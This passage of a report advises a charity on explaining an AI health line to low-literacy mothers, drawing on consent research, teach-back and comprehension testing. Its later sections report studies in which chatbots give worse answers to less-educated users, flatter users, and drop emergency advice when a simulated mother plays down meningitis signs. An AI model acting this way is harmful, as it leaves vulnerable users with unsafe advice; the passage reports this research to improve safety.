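The Pemba average hides large differences between messages. The table gives the percentage of caregivers who produced each answer unprompted.

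| What caregivers needed to know | Form only | Talk | Talk and slides | Talk and play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm enters through bare feet | 18% | 87% | 84% | 90% |
| The drug might have side effects | 27% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| The trial tests which tablet kills more worms | 2% | 19% | 26% | 21% |
| Caregivers and researchers can see the child's information | 14% | 24% | 26% | 36% |
| The child can stop taking part | 13% | 27% | 18% | 23% |
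| Stopping has no consequences | 5% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

A single talk taught caregivers how worms infect children, but no method taught more than 27% of them that they could withdraw. An earlier study on the island, *Informed consent procedure in a double blind randomized anthelminthic trial* (Palmeirim, Ross and colleagues, 2020), gave 254 caregivers a pamphlet, a talk, both or neither. The pamphlet made no difference. The talk clearly improved the answers to seven of 17 questions, but not to the one about withdrawal. The withdrawal question had four options, and 43% of the caregivers who had been told nothing chose the right one, compared with 31% after the talk, which is little better than guessing.

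"You can stop at any time" is a simple sentence, and people in the pooled studies understood it better than anything else. Caregivers on Pemba probably had trouble with it because it contradicted what they knew about doctors and officials. Most of them believed that a child who left the trial would get no treatment, a sensible guess for anyone used to a clinic where patients take what the doctor offers or go home. Palmeirim and colleagues also suggest that people trusted a study that the government and the schools had approved, and saw no need to understand the details.

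Politeness may also have affected the answers. Most Gambians who had heard the standard explanation felt that leaving a trial early was morally wrong, and people in both groups saw a thumbprint on the form as a promise. If a researcher asks a participant with these views whether she can leave, she may say no because she thinks leaving would be wrong.

The Gambian film conveyed this message better. Most of its viewers said they were free to leave the trial. One explained, "What we always think is that our doctors will be angry", but said the film had changed this belief. It may have helped that the trial's own staff, whose anger viewers feared, appeared on screen. This is a guess, and focus-group members may have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it suggests that such a message needs to come from someone with the authority to give permission.

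People who have learned a fact may still fail to draw the obvious conclusion from it. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90% of factual questions correctly after either a video or a written form. Only about 35% in each group correctly answered the one question whose answer they had to work out.

The charity's first message has both weaknesses. People expect a health service to keep an eye on a sick child, much as trial participants expect ordinary care (the therapeutic misconception). A mother may also remember that no nurse hears her message but not realise that nobody will notice if her child gets worse tonight. The message should mention the expectation and spell out the conclusion: "You may think a nurse will ring tomorrow. Nobody will ring. If she gets worse, you must take her to the clinic." The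 health worker could say the same thing in person, since mothers know her and she understands what the clinic does and doesn't do.

### Choosing for a health line

Consent research can guide the charity's choices only by analogy, because its participants were learning about a trial, not a computer program. The evidence on language probably carries over best.

A translation can still contain errors after native speakers have checked it. When the Gambian team made its film, three professional linguists recorded the narration and three more native speakers confirmed it. According to Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues (2014), *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population*, reviewers then found that one narrator had said "lower abdominal pain" instead of "abdominal pain" and that the narration omitted nausea. In a pilot with 42 volunteers, four people asked for changes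 because the Fula narrator used the wrong dialect. Only four of the volunteers were Fula, so all of them may have objected. A charity that tests its Hindi messages mainly on people who speak standard Hindi could confuse all the mothers who speak Bhojpuri or Awadhi at home and still get good overall results.

A correct translation can also be too formal. A young Zimbabwean called the Shona phrase for "risks and discomfort" too deep to understand. Another said the consent form was not in "the simple Ndebele that we read on WhatsApp". *Beyond translations, perspectives for researchers to consider to enhance comprehension* (Busisiwe, Seeley and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 studies relating to sub-Saharan Africa and describes some alternatives. A team in Kenya compiled a dictionary of research terms with local people, and researchers in Ghana argued for building the explanation around local values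 rather than translating an approved English text. The charity could ask a few mothers how they would tell a sister that a computer answers the line, and record their wording.

If the line uses AI and greets a mother in Bhojpuri, she will assume that it also understands Bhojpuri. The charity should greet callers only in dialects in which it has tested the speech recognition, or tell them which language to use for their questions.

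Recorded speech gives everyone the same checked wording, while a live speaker can answer questions and notice when someone looks confused. The Gambian team recommended using both, with the film replacing the first part of the consent interview and a conversation following it. A chatbot can play a recording and then take questions, but its answers about the line itself should also be recordings, as with the fifteen facts the charity left out of its five messages. For any other question about the service, it should give a staff member's number.

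Pictures are most useful for things people can see. A ten-second clip of a child breathing fast, with the chest drawing in below the ribs, may teach a danger sign better than a description. It is much harder to draw that no person is listening. Pictures also draw attention to whatever they show. The Zimbabwean film included a finger prick for a blood sample, and its viewers seemed to dwell on this more than people who had heard the sheet read aloud. That was useful because the prick was a real drawback of taking part. A film about the health line that lingers on a happy mother holding her phone would draw attention away from the service's drawbacks.

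Film can build trust as well as knowledge. Young Zimbabweans said that seeing real staff and places convinced them the study was not a hoax. Footage of the charity's office could similarly help a mother tell its line from a fraud. But if she sees nurses there, she may think they answer the messages.

The village health worker can explain the line in the mother's own dialect, take questions and come back next month. Busisiwe and colleagues give reasons for caution about such helpers. Some consent procedures use a literate witness to protect a person who cannot read, but researchers worry that the witness may impose an opinion or pass on only part of the information. Most studies also test only the participants, not how well the explainer communicates, although researchers often have a limited grasp of the legal and clinical terms. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh mostly trusted the pneumonia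 app in the video, and nearly all thought a patient would believe them over the app. A helper who trusts a system too much could pass that trust on to a whole village. The charity should check what the health worker understands before she explains the line to anyone, and make sure mothers can also learn about it without her, since some will have questions they don't want a neighbour to know about.

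Group sessions are cheap, and everyone hears the answer to one person's question. They work particularly well when people share a phone. In Zimbabwe, researchers explained the survey to all eligible members of a household together, then asked for consent and tested comprehension individually. If the mother's husband and mother-in-law attend a session about the health line, they too learn that no nurse is listening. But that session is a poor place to discuss who can play back her messages. The Gambian team ran separate focus groups for men and women so that people would speak more freely, and the charity could do the same.

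Explanations should be short in any medium. A Zimbabwean viewer complained that nine minutes was too long to pay attention and asked for five, and people who had heard the paper version also found that it contained too much. A health line has to be far briefer, because a mother with a sick child won't sit through even five minutes. The line should also repeat its explanations, since the Gambian projections imply that people forget half of even a good explanation within about ten weeks, and a mother who attends a session in April may not need the line until July. Repeating everything each time would bore her, as the narrator bored the Gambian viewer, which is another reason to play each message only when it applies.

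Put together, these choices give a plan for the charity's five messages:

| Message | At a village session | While using the line |
|---|---|---|
| A computer answers; nobody will call back | The health worker says it and takes questions | A recording at the start of each session |
| It cannot see or hear the child | Mothers practise describing a cough | The line asks about age and breathing |
| It can sound sure and be wrong | The health worker plays a real wrong answer about a dose | A recording with any reply about medicine |
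| Danger signs mean going to the clinic now | A short clip of fast breathing | A recording whenever someone reports an illness |
| Anyone with the phone can play the messages | Only in a session for women | A recording before a private subject |

Playing a wrong answer aloud is the least tested idea in the plan. It would let mothers hear that an error sounds just like good advice, which is hard to explain. The health worker would have to give the correct dose immediately afterwards, and some listeners might still remember the wrong one.

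### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Research staff explain a trial before people join and then see the participants again. The Gambian malaria trial scheduled seven visits in the six weeks after enrolment, so a participant who had misunderstood something had several chances to find out. But the mother uses the health line alone, perhaps at night, so a misunderstanding can go uncorrected until it does harm.

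Using the line often also teaches her things the charity never said. If its first 20 answers turn out well, she will have learned from experience that it is reliable, and a recorded warning is unlikely to outweigh that. Trial participants rarely get such steady feedback about what they were told. But frequent use also helps the charity, which can spread its messages over many conversations, while a consent interview has to fit everything into one sitting.

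A trial's procedures are largely fixed in advance, and researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval to change them. But a health line may change overnight when a supplier updates the language model or the charity adds a memory feature. The Zimbabwean films cost only about $500 to develop, but a film about an AI system could be out of date within months, and every language version would need replacing. Short recordings are easier to replace one at a time. The health worker's explanation is harder to update, because she will keep describing the old version until somebody tells her about the change.

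The voice that gives the explanation matters too. In a drug trial, a person explains the drug. On the health line, a warning about the program may come in the same synthetic voice as the program's advice, so the mother may not notice where the warning ends and the advice begins. The health worker could record the warnings to separate them, but hearing the health worker's voice could also convince the mother that she is on the line. The charity would have to try both versions with a few mothers.

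Finally, these trials mostly measured knowledge, which is only part of what the charity needs. Gouda and colleagues also recorded whether people decided to join the study, and the videos made no clear difference to that decision. A mother who can repeat all five messages may still give the wrong dose at midnight if she can't reach the pharmacist.

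## Testing whether users have understood

After the charity has recorded its messages and held its village sessions, it has to find out what mothers have understood. The quickest methods, an "I agree" button or the question "Do you understand?", don't measure comprehension. Someone may tap the button just to reach the next screen.

To answer "Do you understand?", the mother has to compare what she believes with the facts, which she can't do if she has the facts wrong. If she thinks a nurse hears her messages, she will sincerely answer yes. She may also say yes to avoid seeming slow, or to avoid suggesting that the health worker explained the system badly.

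### What people report and what they know

Coleman (2026), in *Assessing patients’ understanding*, cites a review of 28 studies in which hospital patients knew little about their diagnoses and medicines and were poor at judging how well they understood them, though Coleman notes that they may just have overstated their understanding. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to understanding. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* (O’Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 261 people in a cancer trial, in which 91% were satisfied with how difficult the information was but 51% had misunderstood randomisation. It also describes interviews in which 40% of research participants had not felt able to ask questions. Inviting questions therefore misses many confused people, either because they don't feel able to ask or because they don't realise they are confused.

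O'Sullivan and colleagues surveyed 115 research staff in Ireland and the UK, and 101 of them (88%) said they checked whether participants had understood. Of those 101, who could give several answers, 93 encouraged questions and 89 asked participants if they had understood. Only 35 used teach-back, which means asking a person to repeat an explanation in their own words, correcting any mistakes and asking again.

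Even the 88% is probably too high for consent discussions in general. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite an analysis of 82 recorded discussions, nearly 83% of which contained no check of understanding. The figures are not directly comparable because the recordings involved different staff, but people who volunteer for a survey about consent are probably more interested than most in doing it well.

### Teach-back step by step

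Teach-back is a loop, and it works best on one or two points at a time:

1. Explain the point in everyday words.
2. Ask the person to say it back in her own words, or to show what she would do.
3. Compare her answer with the point and note what is missing or wrong.
4. Explain that part again in different words.
5. Ask again, and repeat until she has it right.

The question in step 2 should check how clearly the explainer spoke, rather than test the user. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) suggests asking, "Just to be sure I was clear, how will you take your new medicine?" If two or three new explanations fail, the explainer should try another method, such as a picture or a demonstration, according to a protocol for kidney patients in *Influence of teach-back strategy on hemodialysis related knowledge level, self-efficacy and self-management*.

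Suppose the village health worker has just explained the charity's line to the mother with the coughing child. "I want to check that I explained this well," she says. "You send a message tonight, and the answer tells you to give fluids. What happens after that?" The mother says the nurse will ring in the morning. Rather than tell her she is wrong, the health worker says, "I didn't make that clear. A computer answers, and no nurse hears you, so nobody will ring. If your daughter gets worse in the night, who has to notice?" The mother says, "I do."

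The health worker then asks the mother what would make her leave for the clinic. "Fast breathing," the mother says, "or if she won't drink." She has left out the third sign, so the health worker adds that a child who will not wake must also go, and asks the mother how she would explain the signs to her sister-in-law. This time the mother names all three.

The opening question works because, like the open questions in the mental-models interviews, it doesn't give the answer away. It also asks about tonight, so the mother can't just recite "a computer answers you".

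### How good the evidence for teach-back is

Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, reviewed 20 studies and found teach-back effective in 19. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because they rated only four of the studies as strong, nine as moderate and seven as weak. The studies also measured different things, from knowledge of medicines to happiness and hospital readmissions, so the count doesn't show how large the benefit is.

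In one of the studies, 86% of 42 hospital patients with lung disease used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all of them did after a second. However, the study had no comparison group, and it tested a skill that staff can see.

The study with the setting closest to a health line involved 637 users of an Australian telephone health service. Callers who had teach-back were more confident about what to do and knew more about the services available, but both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

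It isn't clear how long the benefit lasts. In an American study of 171 people with diabetes, adding teach-back to a lesson improved recall straight afterwards but not two weeks later. But a trial of 83 people with diabetes in Iran found better knowledge after six weeks. Teach-back may therefore be more reliable for finding misunderstandings on the day than for helping people remember facts.

The most striking results come from a hospital in Anhui, China. For *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited pregnant women who had scored 27 or less out of 34 on a test of maternal health literacy, and analysed results for 258 of them. All the women attended three education sessions, and half, chosen by coin toss, also did teach-back at the end of each. Six weeks after the birth, 50% of the teach-back group scored above 27,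 compared with 8.5% of the others. The teach-back group was also more likely to breastfeed exclusively (59%, compared with 17%).

The teach-back sessions totalled 165 minutes against 125, though, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra 40 minutes with a nurse. Half the teach-back group still scored 27 or less. About three quarters of the women had been to college and they filled in the questionnaire on their own devices, so their "limited health literacy" was quite different from the mother's situation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the trial gives no solid evidence on long-term effects.

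### Whether a chatbot could run teach-back

A village health worker can do teach-back with a few dozen mothers, but the line may have thousands of users. A language model can ask a question, judge the reply and explain again, so it could in principle carry out the whole process. MRCT Center (2026), a research-ethics group, describes a review that lists teach-back among seven uses of language models in informed consent. No published trial appears to have tested a chatbot that does the whole process. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai, 2026) proposes such a system for dentists but relies on indirect evidence.

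Researchers have built several of the parts. *PaniniQA* (2023) used early OpenAI models to write questions about a patient's discharge instructions, mark each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and explain the marking. In *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 score how much of a health lesson people could recite. Before the trial, they compared its scores with those of three senior nurses for 30 volunteers. Agreement was 0.87 when the model received the audio and 0.72 when it received an uncorrected transcript, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A voice line that converts speech to text before grading it could therefore misjudge more mothers. A recited lesson is also easier to grade than an explanation in someone's own words.

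The animated nurse in *"Digital Clinicians" Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education* comes closest to a full cycle of teaching and checking. It asks patients questions throughout a lesson on injecting themselves. If it can't understand a patient's reply twice in a row, it gives the correct answer and moves on. This avoids repeating the question endlessly, but the nurse moves on without confirming that the patient has understood, and these patients may be the ones who most need help.

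*Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that quizzed hospital patients and gave them feedback. Nurses checked its records daily and stepped in if a patient seemed to have misunderstood. Of the 88 patients in the analysis, 16 were illiterate. The median knowledge score was 80 out of 100 for patients who used the chatbot and 75 for those who had ordinary teaching. Chatbot users took up a median of 5 minutes of nurses' time, compared with 23 for the others. But the trial excluded anyone unable or unwilling to use a smartphone, and the chatbot used quizzes with feedback rather than teach-back.

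The charity could sensibly have the line play one recorded question when a mother registers, such as "If your child gets worse tonight, what will you do?" A program would grade her answer and play a recorded correction if she needed one. After two failures, it would send the health worker a request to visit. The charity should compare the program's grades with grades given by people who speak the local dialect, and worry most about wrong answers that the program accepts. It should never withhold advice until a mother passes.

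Automated teach-back could also strengthen a mother's belief that somebody is looking after her child, which the charity's first message is meant to correct. The system asks her to explain what she will do and patiently corrects her, as a good nurse would.

### Choosing the questions

Teach-back corrects one person's understanding. To find out how many users understand a message, the charity has to ask a sample of them the same question and score their answers. The questions in the table are about the charity's own messages.

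| Instrument | Example | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What happens after you send a message? | Shy people say too little; somebody has to grade the answers |
| Multiple choice | Who answers you: a nurse, a doctor, a computer, or you don't know? | The right answer is in the question; people guess |
| True or false | A nurse hears your message. | Half of all guesses are right; polite people tend to agree |
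| Audio questionnaire | A recording asks the question, and she points to a symbol | Recording errors and unfamiliar dialects |
| Behavioural test | Does she ring the pharmacist before giving a new medicine? | People behave better when someone is watching |

The type of test can greatly change the result. In *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* (2014), MacQueen, Chen and colleagues read a consent form for an imaginary HIV-prevention trial to 80 women in Tanzania. Half the women, chosen at random, then judged 39 statements true or false and got an average of 32.4 right. The others answered open questions covering the same 39 points and mentioned an average of 23.8. Both groups rated about 34 of the points as easy to understand, so the women's own ratings gave the highest estimate of their understanding.

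Guessing could account for most of the gap between the two tests. If women know 25.8 of the 39 points on average and guess the other 13.2, they will get half of those right and score 32.4. That leaves a difference of only 2 points between the groups. Guessing is probably not the whole explanation, though. MacQueen and colleagues note that cultural or gender norms may make women reticent, which would lower their scores on open questions. Open questions also did worst where one question had to bring out eight separate benefits.

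The same arithmetic applies to the charity's results. If 80% of mothers answer a true-or-false question correctly, perhaps only 60% know the answer, because half of the remaining 40% would guess right. If the question had four options, about 73% would know the answer. These corrections assume that mothers who don't know the answer are equally likely to choose each option. A mother who agrees with everything out of politeness will get every true statement right and every false one wrong, so the charity should use both true and false statements and have somebody other than her own health worker ask the questions.

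The best-developed instrument for people who cannot read comes from the Gambia. For *Digitised audio questionnaire for assessment of informed consent comprehension*, Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues (2014) wrote 34 questions about taking part in a trial and had native speakers record them in Mandinka, Wolof and Fula. Other speakers translated the recordings back to catch errors. Participants heard each question from a laptop and either answered aloud or pointed to a symbol on the screen, such as a star, a fish or a bicycle. Practice questions, including one about the main ingredient of *domoda*, a local groundnut dish, explained the format. People could also say "I don't know", which reduces guessing and the temptation to say what the interviewer seems to want.

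The team tried the questionnaire on 250 people in two studies, most of whom had no Western education, and dropped eight questions that fitted poorly with the rest. They kept five others that also fitted poorly, including one about the right to withdraw, because these were essential to consent. When about half the participants answered again a week later, their scores were very similar (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the questionnaire is consistent, though people can also repeat the same misunderstanding. The scores correlated only weakly (0.31) with those from a shorter questionnaire on understanding.

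The questionnaire takes 22 minutes on average, which is far too long for a health line, but the charity could copy its format, sending one question per message. It shouldn't copy the scoring, which awards a point for "I don't know", because a mother who doesn't know the danger signs is at as much risk as one who gets them wrong.

### Watching what users do

To find out whether a mother acts on what she knows, a staff member could give her a story about an invented child and a test phone with the pharmacist's number saved in it, and let the line recommend a medicine. The staff member asks her to do whatever she would do at home, and notes whether she rings the pharmacist.

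The charity tells mothers to ring before giving any new medicine, so the mother should ring even if the dose is right. Staff can therefore test whether mothers follow this rule without deceiving anyone. They need to plant an error only for other questions, such as whether mothers notice a wrong dose themselves or respond to the line's warning that it may be mistaken. For those tests, staff should give some mothers a right answer and others a wrong one. Otherwise the charity can't distinguish a mother who spots errors from one who rejects every answer, and the reliance calculation depends on that difference.

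Planted errors are common in laboratory studies of chatbots, mostly with students and online panels, but they are riskier with a mother who came to learn about a service for her child. The charity should use an invented medicine, so that nobody can give the false dose to a real child, and should never plant an error on the live line. Warning participants beforehand that some answers are wrong will make them more careful than they are at home, but saying nothing deceives them. A reasonable compromise, subject to an ethics committee's approval, is to tell each mother beforehand that the child in the test is invented, that the test is of the line and not of her, and that staff will explain everything at the end.

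That explanation, or debriefing, has to happen before she leaves. Staff should tell her which answer was false and why they used it, then ask her to say this back, since she may misunderstand a debriefing like any other explanation. They should delete the false message from the phone, tell anyone who overheard it that it was false, and let her withdraw her results. MacQueen and colleagues debriefed the Tanzanian women even though they had planted no error, to make sure nobody thought she had joined a real trial.

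The charity can also learn from its records without staging a test. If the line recommends a new medicine 400 times in a month and the pharmacist receives 60 calls about its advice, at most 15% of those recommendations led to a call. The figure is crude, because some mothers will have asked the health worker instead and some will have bought nothing, but it reflects what people do at home, unobserved.

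### How many users to test

Suppose the charity asks 30 mothers about the danger signs and 24 answer correctly. The result is 80%, but another 30 mothers might have done better or worse by chance. The Wilson interval gives a range of values for all mothers that fit the result. If *p* is the share who answered correctly, *n* is the number tested and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

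margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 24 correct answers out of 30, the centre is 0.766 and the margin is 0.139, so the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The charity can't tell whether more than a third of mothers have missed the message or only a tenth. If 120 out of 150 answer correctly, the result is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 73% to 86%.

Small samples are still useful while the charity is drafting its messages. If 40% of mothers misunderstand a sentence in the same way, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five mothers will do so. The charity could test each draft on five mothers, fix what they misunderstand and try again, and save the 150 for the version it intends to use.

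The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes the mothers are a random sample of users, but those who attend a weekday village session may be better informed than those who call at night. Testing 150 mothers in one village also reveals less than testing 150 across the district, because the mothers in one village all learned about the line from the same health worker.

### Setting a pass mark for each message

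The charity then has to decide what result is good enough, which depends on what happens to people who misunderstand. The 23.8 points that the Tanzanian women mentioned amount to 61%, and MacQueen and colleagues ask whether that is acceptable but do not answer the question.

Suppose 10,000 mothers use the line in a year, and 200 of them have a child with a danger sign. If 80% understand that they must go to the clinic, about 40 of the 200 will not know to go. If 90% understand, about 20 will not know. If the clinicians judge that the line's other safeguards could catch 20 such cases but not 40, the pass mark for that message is 90%.

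The table gives possible pass marks for all five messages. The last two columns show how many mothers must answer an open question correctly for the lower bound of the Wilson interval to reach the pass mark.

| Message | What a misunderstanding could lead to | Pass mark | Out of 30 | Out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer answers; nobody will call back | She waits for a nurse while the child gets worse | 90% | Not possible | 143 |
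| It cannot see or hear the child | She leaves out the breathing, but the line asks about it | 60% | 24 | 102 |
| It can sound sure and be wrong | She gives a wrong dose, though a warning plays with the reply | 80% | 29 | 130 |
| Danger signs mean going to the clinic now | The child reaches the clinic too late | 90% | Not possible | 143 |
| Anyone with the phone can play the messages | A relative hears something private | 80% | 29 | 130 |

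Even if all 30 mothers in a small test answer correctly, the lower end of the interval is 89%, so a test of that size can't show that at least 90% of mothers understand a message. A message that 92% of mothers understand would usually fail even a test of 150 mothers. The charity would then have to test more people or improve the wording, which is reasonable for messages about danger signs.

The charity should apply each mark separately and ignore the average. Suppose 98%, 96%, 95% and 97% of mothers understand four of the messages, but only 54% understand the one about danger signs. The average is 88%, which would look excellent to a funder even though nearly half of mothers don't know when to leave for the clinic.

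Real consent studies have the same weakness. In the trial by Gouda and colleagues, people passed with five correct answers out of seven, so they could miss any two points, however important. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, the median score was 11 out of 12 for the video and 10 for the written form. These totals don't show that most participants got one particular question wrong.

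### When to test again

People forget, as the Gambian film trial found, so a test straight after a village session gives the most flattering result. The charity could test some mothers on the day, others after a month and others after three months. The mothers need to be different each time because the questions remind people of the answers.

A change to the system can also make users' knowledge out of date. Suppose mothers learn in April that the line keeps nothing about their children, and in June the charity adds a memory for ages and medicines. The mothers who remember the April explanation best will then be the most confident in a false belief. After every update to the model or the memory, the charity should check that each message is still true, rewrite any that isn't, and test the new version on both existing and new users. An update that only makes the voice warmer could also lead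 more mothers to think they are talking to a nurse, so the charity should repeat the question about who answers the line.

Understanding has to be tested separately in each language, and the questionnaire itself has to be tested too. Afolabi, Rennie and colleagues (2018) adapted the Gambian questionnaire for rural Kenya in *An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents*. They had to translate it into Luo and Swahili, write separate versions for adolescents, young adults and parents, and try them out on local people. Only seven questions stayed the same for all three groups.

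The test was taken by 235 Kenyans. On each of the seven open questions, fewer than 20% of the people in at least one group answered correctly. Such low scores are hard to interpret because participants may have forgotten the explanation, never had one, or found the questions unclear. They took the test two to four weeks after consenting, and 49 of the 92 parents had only signed a form that their child brought home. If the charity gets a result like this, it should ask a few mothers what they think the question means before it rewrites the message.

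Combining results across languages can hide a failure, just as combining results across messages can. The charity might test 120 mothers who speak Hindi at home and 30 who speak Bhojpuri, and find that all the Hindi speakers but only 23 of the Bhojpuri speakers understand the danger signs. The message would pass with 143 out of 150, although nearly a quarter of the Bhojpuri speakers wouldn't know when to take their child to the clinic.

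## Changing the product when explanation fails

When a message misses its pass mark, the charity can explain it again, give mothers human help, restrict what the line does, or change the system. Rewriting a recording costs least, so staff may keep doing it. The charity should decide before the first test how many attempts to allow, perhaps two, because mothers go on using the line while staff look for better words.

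### Choosing a response

The worse the possible harm, the less time the charity has to rewrite an explanation before changing the product. If mothers don't realise that the line can't hear a child's breathing, the charity has time to try another draft, because the line asks about breathing anyway. It has to act sooner if they don't know the danger signs.

Staff also need to know whether a mother who understood the message could act on it. If mothers can explain the rule about medicines but still give the dose without ringing the pharmacist, a clearer recording won't help, because something else is stopping them from calling, such as the price of a call or a closed pharmacy.

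A charity that judges a change only by its own budget will restrict the product too much, because it ignores what mothers lose. Refusing every question about doses, for example, costs the charity almost nothing but may mean a day's travel for a mother.

| What the test shows | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers act correctly once they hear another wording | Explain again | Replace a formal Hindi word |
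| Mothers understand but can't carry out the advice alone | Human help | Pay a pharmacist to answer at night |
| A mistake could kill, and nobody within reach would catch it | Restrict the task | Stop giving doses for newborns |
| The product suggests the false belief, or the answers are at fault | Change the system | Take the white coat out of the logo |

### Faults that users can't correct

Some chatbots give worse answers to the people least able to notice the errors. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little schooling or weaker English. On science questions the drops were smaller,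 and GPT-4's could have been due to chance. The MIT team presented the work at a conference in January 2026 (MIT News, *Study*), but the models date from 2023 and 2024. No real users took part, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies are exaggerated.

Later studies found similar results. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) had 15 models question simulated patients about 1,387 medical cases, varying how the patients spoke but not the facts of each case. Diagnostic accuracy differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the least and most educated patients. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), an aid for choosing antidepressants ranked the right entry first 47.6% of the time for simulated patients with limited health literacy and 81.9% of the time for those with proficient health literacy. In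 *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found that 34 models also gave substantially poorer writing help for requests in the least fluent English than for those in the most fluent.

All of these users were simulated, so the size of the gap for real mothers speaking Hindi is unknown. Telling a mother that the line may work less well for people like her would insult her and give her nothing she could act on. The charity could instead have a teacher and a mother who never went to school describe the same illness, and compare the line's replies. If they differ, the line could ask everyone the same short questions about age, breathing and drinking, so that the model receives the same facts however the mother speaks.

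Flattery is another fault that warnings may not fix. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their lives. The chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw no label, some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. For some of those who saw the warning, it included a sentence about the harm this can do.

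Both warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's wish to use it again, all by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or whether they meant to make amends, though the results can't rule out a benefit about as small as the drop in trust. Participants who read the warnings still felt just as understood and cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of "a false sense of protection" and suggest changing the model, for example so that it asks questions before taking the user's side.

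The same fault in a health chatbot could kill a child. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used AI-simulated patients to test three real WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but backed down when the patient made light of them. One simulated mother had a child with an ear infection, a new bad headache and pain from bright light, which can be signs of meningitis. When she said it was late, the chatbot agreed that the clinic visit could wait until morning.

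Disclosure might still help people avoid poor systems. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market. In each round, participants either made a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or handed it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. Showing each system's accuracy while withholding the quality of its data helped people avoid the poor systems, though it helped less when most systems were poor.

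Even with full information, people relied too little on good systems. In a market with many poor systems, people who saw both measures avoided the bad ones but handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They did about 20% worse than if they had handed over every decision. The gains from disclosure also came from choosing among ten systems, and the mother has only one, so accuracy figures would be more useful to the charity when it chooses a supplier.

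### Leaving memory off until someone asks

The charity could leave saved memory off instead of explaining it to every mother. When a session ended, the line would forget everything it had used to answer, though the charity's separate recordings would remain. It would ask the child's age each time, and about allergies before naming any medicine. If a mother complained about repeating herself, it would offer to remember that one child's details, explain who else might hear them, and save them only if she agreed.

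Mittal and colleagues discovered by accident that a chatbot can confuse people who share a phone number. Their simulated patients in Kenya all wrote from one WhatsApp number, much like a family sharing a phone, and the chatbot addressed a farmer as the new mother who had written before him. Limiting its memory to a single session fixed this.

With memory off, the model also doesn't see notes about a user's schooling or village. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worry that such notes could have the same effect as the biographies in their study. Leaving memory off won't remove the whole gap, because the model can still react to how someone speaks.

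Not remembering earlier sessions is inconvenient and sometimes unsafe, because a frightened mother may forget to mention an allergy. When a child has a long illness, the line should therefore offer to remember at the first session rather than wait for a complaint.

### Refusing and referring

A line can refuse some questions and send the mother to a person. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), when a young woman asked a menstrual health chatbot how to care for her throat after a tonsil operation, it reminded her what it covered and advised her to see a health provider. High-risk questions need more than that reply, because the mother may have nobody to see.

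For the charity, clinicians would first list the questions that the line must not answer, such as doses for newborns, and the signs that always mean going to the clinic. A separate program with fixed rules would check every message for them. When it found one, the line would play a recording that says what it can't help with, what to do now and who to ring. The rules must be outside the language model because a worried mother may talk the model out of its advice, as the simulated patients did.

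The product also has to keep urgent conversations open. In Kenya, the chatbot warned a new mother about dangerously high blood pressure, but the session closed when she replied politely. Another woman's concern went to a clinician for review, but the software returned her to the main menu, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of a person. The developers stopped sessions from closing while a danger sign was unresolved and sent such conversations to a queue for human staff.

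The Kenyan chatbot kept its emergency advice in two of nine scenarios in which patients played down their symptoms before the changes, and in all of them afterwards. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because one language model both played the patients and graded the conversations, the team added scenarios between rounds, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the testing tool. The revised South African chatbot still fell short. It no longer agreed that the child with suspected meningitis could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than "clinic or pharmacy soon".

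### Having experts check the answers

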